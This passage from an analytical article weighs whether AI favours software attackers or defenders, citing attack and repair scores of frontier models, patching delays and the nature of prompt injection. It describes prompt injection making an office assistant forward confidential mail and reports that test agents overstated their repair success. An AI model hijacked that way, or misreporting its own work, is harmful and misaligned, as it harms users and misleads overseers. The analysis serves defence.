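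The results of Heldt and colleagues also suggest that the top American models have little advantage over Chinese models in attack. Three Chinese models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, had average attack scores between 0.52 and 0.59, close to the 0.60 of Anthropic's Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.13, though its safeguards may have lowered its score. All three Chinese models scored lower on repair than on attack. One test on five environments can't establish how long defenders' head start lasts. It is probably months, whereas many devices stay in use for years.

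### The case for attackers and the case for defenders

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI favours attackers because cheap attempts can be worthwhile even if nearly all of them fail, while defenders have to protect every target, including obscure systems that were never worth a skilled attacker's time. OpenAI's Linux project illustrates this imbalance. It found 948 flaws at an average cost of $1,279 each, and the kernel's developers have to fix all of them, while an attacker needs only one.

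The best argument on the defenders' side is that one repair stops every attacker from using a flaw on the systems where it is installed. Developers can also search their code for flaws before they release it, when attackers can't yet reach it. Some protections, such as dividing a network into isolated parts, work against many flaws, including unknown ones. Zhuo and colleagues also think defence is still possible, and want defenders to build AI agents that attack their own systems first, under strict controls.

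This reply is strong for products that update themselves, such as web browsers, but much weaker for equipment that nobody updates. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 the security company SonicWall urged customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately. An unknown number will keep using them.

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit eventually, because AI will let developers catch most flaws before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion for any program in which defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The new proofs make this more plausible than it was in 2019, because they can rule out a whole type of flaw in a piece of code.

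The main objection is that people will suffer attacks long before that point, and some software may never reach it. Finding flaws has so far improved faster than fixing them. Abbasi argues that only automatic repair can close the gap, but the agents in the October experiment often produced incomplete repairs and overstated their success. Installing well-tested patches automatically seems a safer first step, because it speeds up the process without relying on a model's judgement.

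The evidence doesn't yet show that attackers have gained more overall. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) uses data from 2025, before the latest models, so Glasswing and Mythos can't have caused the slower patching it found. Google has since reported that the number of newly disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). That is consistent with attackers and defenders both finding more flaws while users fail to keep up, but some of the increase comes from defenders disclosing flaws to fix them.

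### Why prompt injection doesn't fit the calculation

An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Once a programmer corrects those lines, attackers have one fewer flaw to find. Defenders can win in the calculation because they can keep fixing flaws until none are left.

Defenders can't exhaust prompt injections in the same way. Suppose a million different wordings would make an office assistant forward confidential mail, and further training blocks 99.9% of them. A thousand still work, and an attacker needs only one. Training has made the best models much harder to hijack, partly because a model that learns to resist one wording may also resist similar ones. But developers can't list the remaining wordings or tell when they have blocked the last one, and the next version of the model may be vulnerable to different ones.

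The calculation fits the ordinary software around the model much better. An assistant has a limited number of tools, and data can leave by a limited number of routes. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used without first finding every email that might have exploited it. AI tools that search for such routes could therefore help defenders of AI agents the way they help defenders of a browser, provided the agent can still do its job once the routes are closed.
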